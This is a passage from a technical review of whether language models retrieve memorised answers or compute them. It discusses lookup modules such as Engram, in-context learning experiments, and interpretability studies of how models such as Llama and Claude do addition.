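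This fits the formula for a table with an encoder, *M(p) = T(E(p))*, well. The first stage fills the table T, and the second changes the encoder E so that ordinary questions lead to the same entries as [X]. Measurements inside the model fit this account. After the second stage, the vector for [X] had moved closer to those for related questions, including wordings the model had not trained on, but no closer to those for unrelated questions.

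So a model can memorise by rote and still answer correctly when the prompt is reworded. This supports the lookup view for facts, provided the lookup key is an encoded form of the prompt rather than its exact words. It also means that correct answers to reworded prompts aren't by themselves evidence that a model computes its answers.

The stored facts were much harder to combine. The model learned who a person's mother was and where the person had studied, then had to name the university of the mother's child. Memorising the first kind of fact for 20 rounds raised accuracy from 14% to 36%, but 5, 10 or 15 rounds made no difference. Accuracy was 95% when both facts were in the prompt. Reversing a relation, such as asking for a mother's child, was also difficult. Accuracy reached 26% after training on some reversed examples, compared with 100% when the original fact was in the prompt. The model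 could evidently do the reasoning, but struggled when the facts were stored in its weights.

### A lookup table built into the network

Ordinary transformers have no separate part for lookup. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that this is wasteful. They cite an earlier study in which a model took about six layers to recognise the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its internal state for "Wales" first represented the country, then a title, and later Diana herself. Many phrases are equally fixed, so a model could look them up in a table in a single step.

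The Engram module looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens at each position. It first merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. That still leaves about 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, too many for each to have its own row in a table, so Engram uses hashing to turn each sequence into a row number. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row number, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table, and joins the results. Two phrases that share a row in one table will usually have different rows in the others.

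Each row holds a vector that the network learns during training. The same words always retrieve the same vector, whether "the bank" is beside a river or on a high street. Engram deals with this by comparing the retrieved vector with the model's current vector, which already carries information from the rest of the text. The comparison gives a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. Leaving out a small smoothing step, the module then computes:

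*new vector = current vector + gate × retrieved content*

If the retrieved content doesn't suit the context, the gate moves towards 0 and the content contributes little. The lookup is exact and depends on only two or three tokens, but the gate's value depends on computation over the whole preceding text.

Cheng and colleagues then asked how many of a model's parameters should go in the table. They started from a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token, leaving most of its parameters idle. They moved idle parameters from experts to the table while keeping the total size and the computation per token constant. Loss on unseen text fell and then rose as the table grew. In a model with about 10 billion parameters, it was 1.7248 with no table and 1.7109 with about 20% of the idle parameters in the table.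 With about 60% in the table, the model did roughly as well as with none. The best share was 20% to 25% at both model sizes they tried.

The improvement is small, about 1.4% in perplexity, but it carried over to a larger model. This larger version of Engram has 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the table. On every benchmark the researchers list, it scored higher than a model of the same size without a table. The scores below are percentages.

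| Test | Without table | With table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 58.0 | 62.7 | 4.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

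Cheng and colleagues emphasise that reasoning gained more than knowledge. This is true of BBH, but C-Eval gained almost as much, and mathematics gained less than either set of exam questions. The small gains on TriviaQA and PopQA are more surprising, because these tests depend most directly on stored facts. A key of two or three tokens can identify a phrase but rarely a whole question, so the table is very unlikely to be storing answers.

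The researchers think the table saves the early layers from having to assemble common phrases, leaving more layers for everything else. When they compared internal vectors in the two models, the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without the table. Attention also seems to have more capacity for distant text. After further training on long documents, the Engram model scored 97.0% on a test of finding several items hidden in a long text, compared with 84.2% for the model without the table.

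By contrast, Geng and colleagues found that Khandelwal and colleagues' table of next words usually made models worse at multi-step problems. That table was added after training and acted directly on the final prediction, so it could replace a computed answer with a retrieved one. Engram adds its entries at the second and fifteenth of 30 layers, and the network learns to compute with them.

The U-shape shows that lookup and computation complement each other in a network with a separate part for each. It can't show how ordinary models combine the two. A model without a lookup table has to use the same weights for both, and may rebuild a phrase in stages that don't resemble a lookup. Even in the Engram model, better reasoning scores don't show which answers came from stored patterns.

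Later work makes the size of the benefit less certain. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Baidu, reports that DeepSeek has adopted Engram in its V4.1-Flash model. But when the researchers added their own reproduction of Engram to an ordinary transformer with 1 billion parameters, average accuracy rose only from 55.6% to 55.8%, and perplexity didn't improve. This doesn't refute the original result, because they used a different kind of base model.

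In their own version, phrases share a set of components, each with its own gate, so the context can select the financial part of "the bank" and suppress the riverside part. At the same size, this version's average accuracy was also 55.8%, but it was much better at finding a detail in a long text, scoring 44.2% on the hardest test, compared with 25.7% for the plain transformer.

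## Whether a prompt fetches a stored task or teaches a new one

A language model can take on a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a good model continues with "Yellow". This ability is called in-context learning. One explanation is that the examples only identify a task the model already learned in training, so they act as a lookup key. Another is that the model works out the task from the examples, in which case it should also handle tasks that its training text never contained. Researchers have tested these explanations by altering the examples.

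### Examples with the wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of a task with labels assigned at random, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Across 26 datasets and six models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, random labels usually lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones. If the models had learned the task from the pairs of inputs and labels, random labels should have lowered scores much more.

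When there are only two labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance, so the researchers also tried examples whose labels were all wrong. In three of four comparisons, these kept between 92% and 100% of the benefit of correctly labelled examples. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences did more harm, lowering most scores by 3 to 16 points, and leaving out either the texts or the labels was about as bad as giving no examples. The examples apparently helped by showing the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out. Min and colleagues connect this with an earlier suggestion that examples help with "task location", while the ability itself comes from training.

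They also report exceptions, including a set of financial texts on which random labels lowered the model GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found a clearer exception by reversing every label, so that "positive" always meant negative. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would fall below 50%. Small models barely changed their answers, but the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse.

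Large models therefore use the pairs in the prompt, at least when the pairs follow a consistent rule. A model that ignores random labels may be relying on its training only because those labels contain no rule to learn.

Even so, a model could follow reversed labels by fetching its stored idea of a positive review and swapping the names. The same could explain why large models did almost as well when Wei and colleagues replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar". The prompt would then teach only what to call the two groups. Wei and colleagues also tested linear classification, where the right label depends on whether a weighted sum of numbers is above a threshold. Large enough models managed this too, and retrieval is a less natural explanation for that result.

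Further training on written instructions made Google's PaLM models better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", but worse at following reversed labels. Reversing the labels cut an ordinary PaLM model's accuracy to as low as 31%, but never brought an instruction-trained version clearly below the level of guessing. A model may therefore fail to follow reversed labels either because it relies strongly on the usual meaning of words or because it can't learn from examples.

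### Practice examples on the web

Some prompts contain no examples. To classify a review, a researcher can add "It was" to the end and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. Van de Kar, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Prompt, Search! Mining-based Zero-Shot Learning with Language Models*, suspected that this works partly because the training text already contains similar passages. They searched about a tenth of a large web corpus for sentences that came straight after phrases such as "was good" or "was bad", and labelled each sentence by the phrase before it. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on the labelled sentences.

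Over 12 datasets, the fine-tuned model averaged 72.0%, compared with 63.2% for prompting the original model with the same label words. The researchers had used prompting to discard some doubtful mined examples, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two methods. But even without this step, mining did better than prompting on reviews, at 85.4% against 81.7%.

The experiment shows that the web contains plenty of ready-made training examples for such tasks. It doesn't show that a prompted model retrieves those passages, and van de Kar and colleagues call their result only a partial explanation. Of the three wordings they compared, the one with "love" and "hate" was much the best for mining, but the one with "good" and "bad" was the best for prompting. The same wording should have suited both if prompting and mining drew on the same passages in the same way. The fine-tuned model also had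 to classify reviews it had not seen, so it was generalising from the mined sentences.

### A task in a single vector

If a prompt works as a key, researchers should be able to find the key inside the model and use it without the prompt. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) did this for 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital.

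1. Give the model the examples followed by an irrelevant query: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model up to a middle layer and copy the vector at the last arrow. This is the task vector.
3. Start again with a prompt that has no examples: "Corn →".
4. At the same middle layer, overwrite the vector at the arrow with the task vector, then run the remaining layers.

The irrelevant query is necessary because attention lets the arrow read everything before it. If the first prompt had ended with "Corn", the copied vector might already contain the answer "Yellow". With "Plum" in its place, the vector can carry the task but not the answer. In the notation of the paper, slightly simplified, the model's work falls into two parts:

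*task vector = A(examples)*

*answer = f(query, task vector)*

Across seven models, inserting the vector without the examples kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave. With neither examples nor vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet (a → b) but the researchers inserted the vector for capital letters (a → A), the model answered with the capital letter 77% of the time.

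Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced such vectors to a few attention heads. They first recorded each head's average output on good examples of a task. They then ran the model on examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from the good examples, and measured how much this helped:

*effect of a head = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it*

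Of GPT-J's 448 heads, the researchers kept the 10 with the largest effects. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task. The researchers add it to the model's vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

With no examples in the prompt, the function vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only queries that the models could answer with ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J almost never continued with the opposite of x, but it did so 68% of the time with the vector for opposites.

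These vectors are the closest thing researchers have found to an encoded key. Different examples of the same task give similar vectors, as a good encoder should ensure, and the vector selects what the model does next. But the key for capital cities has to work for both France and Japan, so it can't select a particular answer. Todd and colleagues describe the function vector as triggering a procedure, not performing the task. As evidence, they found that adding it in late layers had much less effect, because too little computation remained to carry out the task.

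A simple shift like the one from "king" to "queen" can't produce opposites. If adding a fixed vector v to "happy" gave "sad", adding v to "sad" should give "happy". Adding v twice would then change nothing, which is possible only if v is zero. The later layers must therefore be doing something more complicated with the function vector, which fits Chollet's picture of stored programs far better than a table of stored answers.

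The experiments don't show that the model had stored each task in advance. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the model forms a task vector as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, a model could build a vector for a task it had never seen. Hendel and colleagues used only familiar tasks with one-token answers, and acknowledge that harder tasks may not fit into one vector. The method also doesn't work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors transferred tasks in Qwen3 models, but that the researchers could not get them to trigger tasks without examples in Gemma 3.

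### Rotating the colours

A better test of learning is to teach the model something that contradicts its training text. Computers describe a colour by how much red, green and blue light it contains, each on a scale from 0 to 255, and many tables on the web list (255, 0, 0) as red. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022), the source of Yetman's colour example, tested whether GPT-3 could name colours without relying on such tables.

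The researchers treated each colour's three numbers as a position in space and rotated all 367 colours together. In a quarter turn around the blue axis, for example, the name "red" could move to (255, 255, 0), the code for yellow, while "yellow" moved to (0, 255, 0), the code for green. The rotation makes every stored pair of code and name wrong but keeps the distance between any two names the same. As a control, the researchers also shuffled the names at random, which changed the distances as well.

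The prompt gave the model 63 colour codes with their names. Six were primary and secondary colours, and the rest came from one region of the colour space, such as the shades around red. The model then had to name colours from other regions. In a similar test with compass directions, the prompt might show north, east and northeast as positions in a grid, and the model had to name south, west and southwest. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy.

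| Test | Original | Rotated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, best of three answers | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Colours, first answer | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Directions, best of three answers | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Directions, first answer | 30% | 29% | 8% |

Rotation made almost no difference, so stored pairs can't have contributed much even in the original version. Shuffling made performance much worse, so the model must have been using how the names relate to one another. It would have learned from its training text that navy is a dark blue, and it learned from the prompt where the blues now were. The result is evidence for both stored knowledge and learning from the prompt. Only the largest model did this. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, did about as badly on colours in all three versions.

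The colour scores are less impressive than they look, because Patel and Pavlick accepted any part of the right name. "Blue" counted as correct for "navy blue", and "blue" was in the prompt. A model could therefore earn some of its score by copying the name of the nearest colour in the prompt, which would still work after rotation. It would then be retrieving answers by resemblance, but from the prompt rather than the training data. Copying can't explain the results for directions, because the right names were missing from the prompt.

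### Choosing a known task or solving a new one

Nobody can list the tasks GPT-3 learned from its training text. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead trained small transformers on a fixed number of known tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. Each example paired eight random numbers with an answer, which was their weighted sum plus some noise. The model saw up to 16 examples and had to predict the next answer.

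The researchers compared the model with two ideal methods. One is limited to the tasks in the training data and relies on those that best fit the examples. The other, ridge regression, calculates the weights from the examples without using the list of trained tasks.

A version with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose training included only the weights 1 and 4, and the prompt shows that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6. The hidden weight is evidently about 3. For the same two inputs, a weight of 1 predicts 1 and 2, and a weight of 4 predicts 4 and 8. The second pair is closer, so the first method settles on 4 and answers 20 for an input of 5. Ridge regression calculates:

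*weight = (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) ≈ 2.86*

For an input of 5, it answers about 14.3, close to the true 15. The 0.25 is the experiment's noise level, which pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method, performing excellently on tasks it had trained on and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. Extra training on the same tasks made the model choose among them more strictly until the number of tasks passed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, above which extra training made it better at solving new ones.

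The second result is surprising because choosing among the trained tasks would always have given a lower training error. To check whether the model merely had a blurred memory of too many tasks, Raventós and colleagues built a version of the first method with deliberately blurred tasks. The transformer still outperformed it on new tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, which resembles its role in Nanda and colleagues' experiment with sums modulo 113.

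The number of tasks needed also grew slowly, from roughly 2¹⁴ for eight weights to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, whereas the number needed to cover the space evenly would grow exponentially. A model can therefore learn to solve new tasks without seeing anything close to every possible task.

But the new tasks differed from the training tasks only in their weights. Every task was a weighted sum, so the model could learn a single procedure in training and work out the weights from the prompt. Chollet could fairly describe that as running a stored program on new inputs. It is also unclear how to apply the threshold to language because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them.

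### Copying random tokens

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) took language models trained on real text and tested them on tasks that the text could not contain. In the simplest task, the prompt is a string of random tokens in which a sequence begins to repeat, such as "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids". The right continuation is "node". Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters were right at least 93% of the time. A stored copy of the string can't explain this, because the researchers made the strings up for the test.

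However, the models copied rarer tokens less accurately, which shouldn't happen if they were running a strict copying rule. The correlation between rarity and accuracy was −0.76 in the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters. The researchers estimated rarity from each token's place in the tokeniser's list, where common tokens tend to come first. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training but never closed.

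Models did much worse on slightly harder rules. After several examples of copying one word from a list of four, the largest Pythia model copied the last word correctly 90% of the time but the second word only 22% of the time. A newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 99% and 40%. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but isn't an independent symbolic algorithm.

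The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The second depends on how pure an algorithm has to be to count as one. Rare tokens seldom appear in training, so the model's vectors for them may be poor, and even a perfectly general copying rule would make mistakes with poor vectors. That doesn't explain the trouble with the second word, since those lists used common tokens. There the model seems to have learned the rule only partly, or to have used a simpler one.

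### What sensitivity to wording shows

Chollet bases his view that a prompt works as an address in a store of programs partly on the effect of small changes in wording. But in the copying experiment, accuracy depended on the choice of tokens even though no stored answer existed. Sensitivity to the exact input therefore isn't enough by itself to show that a model is looking something up.

Holtzman and Tan offer another explanation in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*. Even a comma in a prompt may be meaningful. To use invented figures, a well-placed comma in the training text might go with right answers to mathematics problems 80% of the time, and a misplaced one only 40%. A model that predicts text well should then answer less reliably after a carelessly written prompt, because right answers follow such text less often. On this account, a prompt's wording is evidence about what kind of text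 the model is continuing, regardless of whether the model then fetches an answer or calculates one.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside the models. They put the same questions into 12 templates and compared the resulting vectors. For small differences, a standard approximation gives a limit on how far the answers can diverge:

*change in log probability ≤ sensitivity to the vector × distance between the two vectors*

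An image-recognition network brought its vectors for pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. The language models moved their vectors for prompts with the same meaning further apart. In a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between two such vectors rose from near 0 to about 70, which allowed the answers to differ. Forcing the two vectors to be equal at some layer made the answers differ less.

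This suggests that the models don't reduce equivalent prompts to one key, which fits Nikolaou and colleagues' finding that different prompts almost never share a vector. But the distances aren't directly comparable with those for images. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, whereas a distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. Each layer also adds to the vectors, so some of the increase in distance may come from their growing longer. Forcing the vectors to be equal would make the answers more alike under almost any theory of how the model produces them.

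Newer models still show some sensitivity, but the evidence comes from small ones. The largest model in Liu and Chu's study had 4 billion parameters. Sensitivity to small changes varied widely by model and task among the open code models that Djiré and colleagues tested in 2026. Neither study covers the leading commercial models, so they don't show how much those models still depend on wording.

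## What has been found inside the models

Most facts about a model's answers, including their sensitivity to wording, are consistent with both lookup and calculation. Researchers can learn more by changing a model's internal values and seeing what happens. They have done this most thoroughly for short arithmetic problems, which have one right answer and come in thousands of versions that differ only in the numbers.

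### Swapping activations and editing weights

An activation is a number that the model computes while it processes a prompt. Finding information in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. Hendel and colleagues did this when they moved a task vector between prompts. In ablation, which is simpler, researchers set activations to zero or to their average over many prompts.

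Both tests show whether a component affects the answer, but not how. A lack of effect is hard to interpret, because another part of the network may do the same job. If a change has to be many times larger than normal activations, it may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

Editing a model's weights changes the model on every prompt. Researchers remove some of the weights and compare the model's scores on many tasks to find out which abilities depend on them. The scores can't show what the removed weights did, because a model that can no longer do arithmetic could have lost either stored sums or the means of calculating them.

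### Keys and values in every layer

The best-known case for lookup inside a transformer concerns its feed-forward layers. Mor Geva and colleagues observed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that such a layer has almost the same form as a memory with keys and values. Leaving out some constants, the layer computes:

*output = f(x · k₁) × v₁ + f(x · k₂) × v₂ + …*

Here x is the layer's input vector, and each k is a key, a list of weights. The product x · k is large when the input matches the key. The function f typically turns negative matches into zero or nearly zero. Each v is a value, the vector that the layer adds to its output when the key matches. If three keys match with strengths 3, −1 and 1, and f turns the −1 into zero and leaves the others unchanged, the output is 3v₁ + v₃. Researchers call a key with its value a neuron, and a layer typically has four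 times as many neurons as there are numbers in x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow. They found keys that respond to particular phrases or topics, with values that favour suitable continuations.

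But a key-value formula can also calculate. Suppose that x contains two positive numbers, and that the layer's only key is (1, 1) and its only value is 1. For 36 and 59, the match is 36 + 59, so the output is 95. This one-entry memory can add any two positive numbers. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written in key-value form, so the form alone is weak evidence of what a network does.

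A full transformer also has dozens of such layers. The keys in a late layer match against a vector that all the earlier layers have processed, so the model may have done most of the task before the match, just as an encoder can do most of the work before a table lookup. To find out whether a model looks up its answers, researchers have to learn what the keys respond to.

### Partial rules for 226 − 68

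Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their main example is "226−68=", to which the answer is 158. They paired each prompt with a random one, such as "21+17=", to which the answer is 38. They then replaced one component's activations in the first run with those from the second and calculated:

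*effect = ½ × [(P′(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P′(158)) / P′(158)]*

P is an answer's probability before the swap and P′ is its probability after. If a swap raised the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowered the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.2, the effect would be ½ × (4 + 3) = 3.5.

In the smaller Llama model, only a few attention heads had a large effect. They copied the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of "=", where the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. Keeping only the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, preserved most of the model's performance.

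One of these neurons is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one input, such as whether the first number is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of directly raising an answer's score. Each relevant neuron adds a little to the score of 158, until it becomes the most likely answer. A few rules would not be enough to single out 158. For example, the range from 150 to 180 and a rule for the last digit would still leave 168 and 178 as possible answers.

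The researchers wrote a program to compare each neuron's activity with simple numerical patterns, and counted a match if the two overlapped by more than 60%. The program found a match for 91% of the top neurons. When the researchers disabled all the neurons that matched one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems without the pattern.

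Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither memorised sums nor a robust algorithm, but a "bag of heuristics". The case against memorised sums is convincing, because these neurons matter for many pairs of numbers, while a stored sum would matter for only one. The case against a robust algorithm is less certain. The researchers expected the model to fail on problems that matched too few of its heuristics, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons just supported the right answer slightly less strongly. A general method that uses imprecise numbers could fail in the same way.

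They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that the heuristics built up gradually. They saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, whereas the small networks memorised sums modulo 113 before learning a rule. However, their analysis began at step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model could already do arithmetic well, so they could have missed an earlier stage of memorisation.

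### A table of last digits in Claude

The finding about 36+59 in the first section comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward neurons with a substitute network of 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret than neurons because each is active for fewer kinds of text. They traced how features affect one another in this network, then tested the results by changing the activity in the original model.

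When Claude adds 36 and 59, the path for rough size combines "something near 36" and "something near 60" to get a sum near 92, while the path for the last digit combines a 6 and a 9 to get a 5. The researchers call the features that combine the two inputs "lookup table" features, and they compare the last-digit features to the table of single-digit sums that many people know by heart. When they asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

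The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where one period started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In a list of references, it was active after volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the year that came next was 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

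Claude can also use a looked-up result as an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting 9. The rest of the prompt, which shows that there is another step, activates other features that use the 9 to reach 27.

This is the clearest lookup in any of the arithmetic studies, but it only maps a pair of last digits to one digit of a sum. To use it, the model first has to recognise that filling a gap in a reference calls for addition, and find the two numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does that. They also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

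### Numbers as positions on circles

A mathematical account of the same ability comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles:

*a → a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100*

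A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. T is the number of steps in one full turn of the circle, so 6, 36 and 96 share a position when T = 10. To add 36 and 59 on that circle, the model turns 6 steps and then 9, ending at 5. On the circle with T = 100, it ends at 95.

On the large circle, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so it would have to be very precise to identify the answer by itself. On the circle with T = 2, they are on opposite sides. The small circles help to separate neighbouring numbers, while the large one separates 95 from 85 or 75.

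To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a sum and changed its first number. They then ran the model on the changed sum, but replaced the vector for the new number with one for the original number, which they had reconstructed from the nine terms in the formula. This had about 86% as much effect on the original answer's score as patching in the model's own 4,096-dimensional vector for the original number. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

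Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps in GPT-J. Attention brings the helices for the two inputs to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. This resembles the method that Nanda and colleagues found for sums modulo 113, but these models were trained on ordinary text. The evidence for the rotation is indirect, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometry that would turn the input helices into the one for the sum. The helix for the sum was less important in Llama than in the other two models.

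### The same adder for numbers and months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same neurons for "6+8=" and "What month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. If the model stored its sums together with their wording, it should need separate entries for the two questions.

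The researchers showed this by patching in both directions. When they moved the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the result of the question about August into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14. When the model got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patched result was still the correct sum 63% of the time. Some errors therefore arose after the addition: the model had often calculated 10 + 20 = 30 but failed to convert 30 to June.

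The sum depends largely on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which works on a circle with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. Two of them deal with odd and even sums. Without those two, the model shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as we would expect if the circles with few steps distinguish close numbers.

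Goodfire, the company where many of the researchers work, calls this a general-purpose addition module in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The philosophical paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes further and calls the algorithm "truly general and reliable". It argues that we can therefore expect the model to add correctly in cases it hasn't seen, as long as it keeps using this circuit.

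The method works for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, but the researchers tested ordinary addition only with numbers up to 100. On a circle with 100 steps, 14 and 114 fall at the same point, and patching in the result for August sometimes made the model answer 114. The researchers also had to enlarge the signals on the circles about tenfold to steer the answer, which Goodfire acknowledges leaves the account incomplete. They did not analyse how the model turns 14 into February.

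### Where the accounts of addition disagree

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that models work out the units, tens and hundreds separately. They looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, then replaced only those neurons' activity with their activity from a different sum. When they did this to the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, with 347 + 231 = 578 as the original sum and 261 + 512 = 773 as the other, the model answered 573, with the last digit from the second sum and the rest from the first.

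Such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The researchers used sums without carrying, so each digit of the answer depended only on its own column. They report that the same mechanisms operate in sums with carries.

| Study | Models | How the models add | Neurons involved |
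|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Many partial rules each raise the scores of likely answers | 200 per layer |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One path finds the rough size and another finds the last digit | Not counted, because the study uses substitute features |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Rotation on several circles | About 1% of GPT-J's neurons |
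| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | A separate circuit for each digit | About 60% per layer in Llama 3 8B |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Parallel sums on circles, shared between tasks | 28 in layer 18 |

None of these studies found a separate entry for each sum, although a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need only about 21,000 parameters at the storage rate Morris and colleagues measured. The studies also agree that the models compute partial results in parallel and combine them, rather than working from right to left as taught in school.

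The studies disagree partly because they describe similar findings differently. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that is active whenever the sum is even as a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues treat it as part of a circle with two steps. Claude's path for last digits does the same job as a circle with ten steps, and its path for rough size could be an imprecise reading of a larger circle. The neuron counts differ partly because the studies used different methods. Baeumel and colleagues counted neurons whose activity varies with a digit, whereas the studies with low counts looked for the neurons that matter most to the answer.

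Other differences between the theories are real. Nikankin and colleagues describe the circles as one part of a mechanism that also includes many other kinds of rules. Baeumel and colleagues argue that separate digit circuits are more structured than a collection of heuristics. The circles easily explain how a model could handle the units digit separately, but no circle represents the tens digit alone. Researchers could compare the theories by using each to predict which sums a model will get wrong, since a missing rule, a blurred circle and a faulty digit circuit should cause different mistakes.

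The evidence is also narrow. Most of these studies use numbers that the model reads as a single token, which in Llama 3 means numbers below 1,000. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) limited its arithmetic experiments to one Llama model because the other models it examined split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. The studies therefore can't show how a model adds ten-digit numbers, which have too many possible sums for a model to store in a table. Most of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all are old by 2026 standards. GPT-J dates from 2021, and even the 2026 study used a Llama model from 2024. The tests also required an immediate answer, whereas current models often write out long chains of thought.

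### Removing the weights used for recitation

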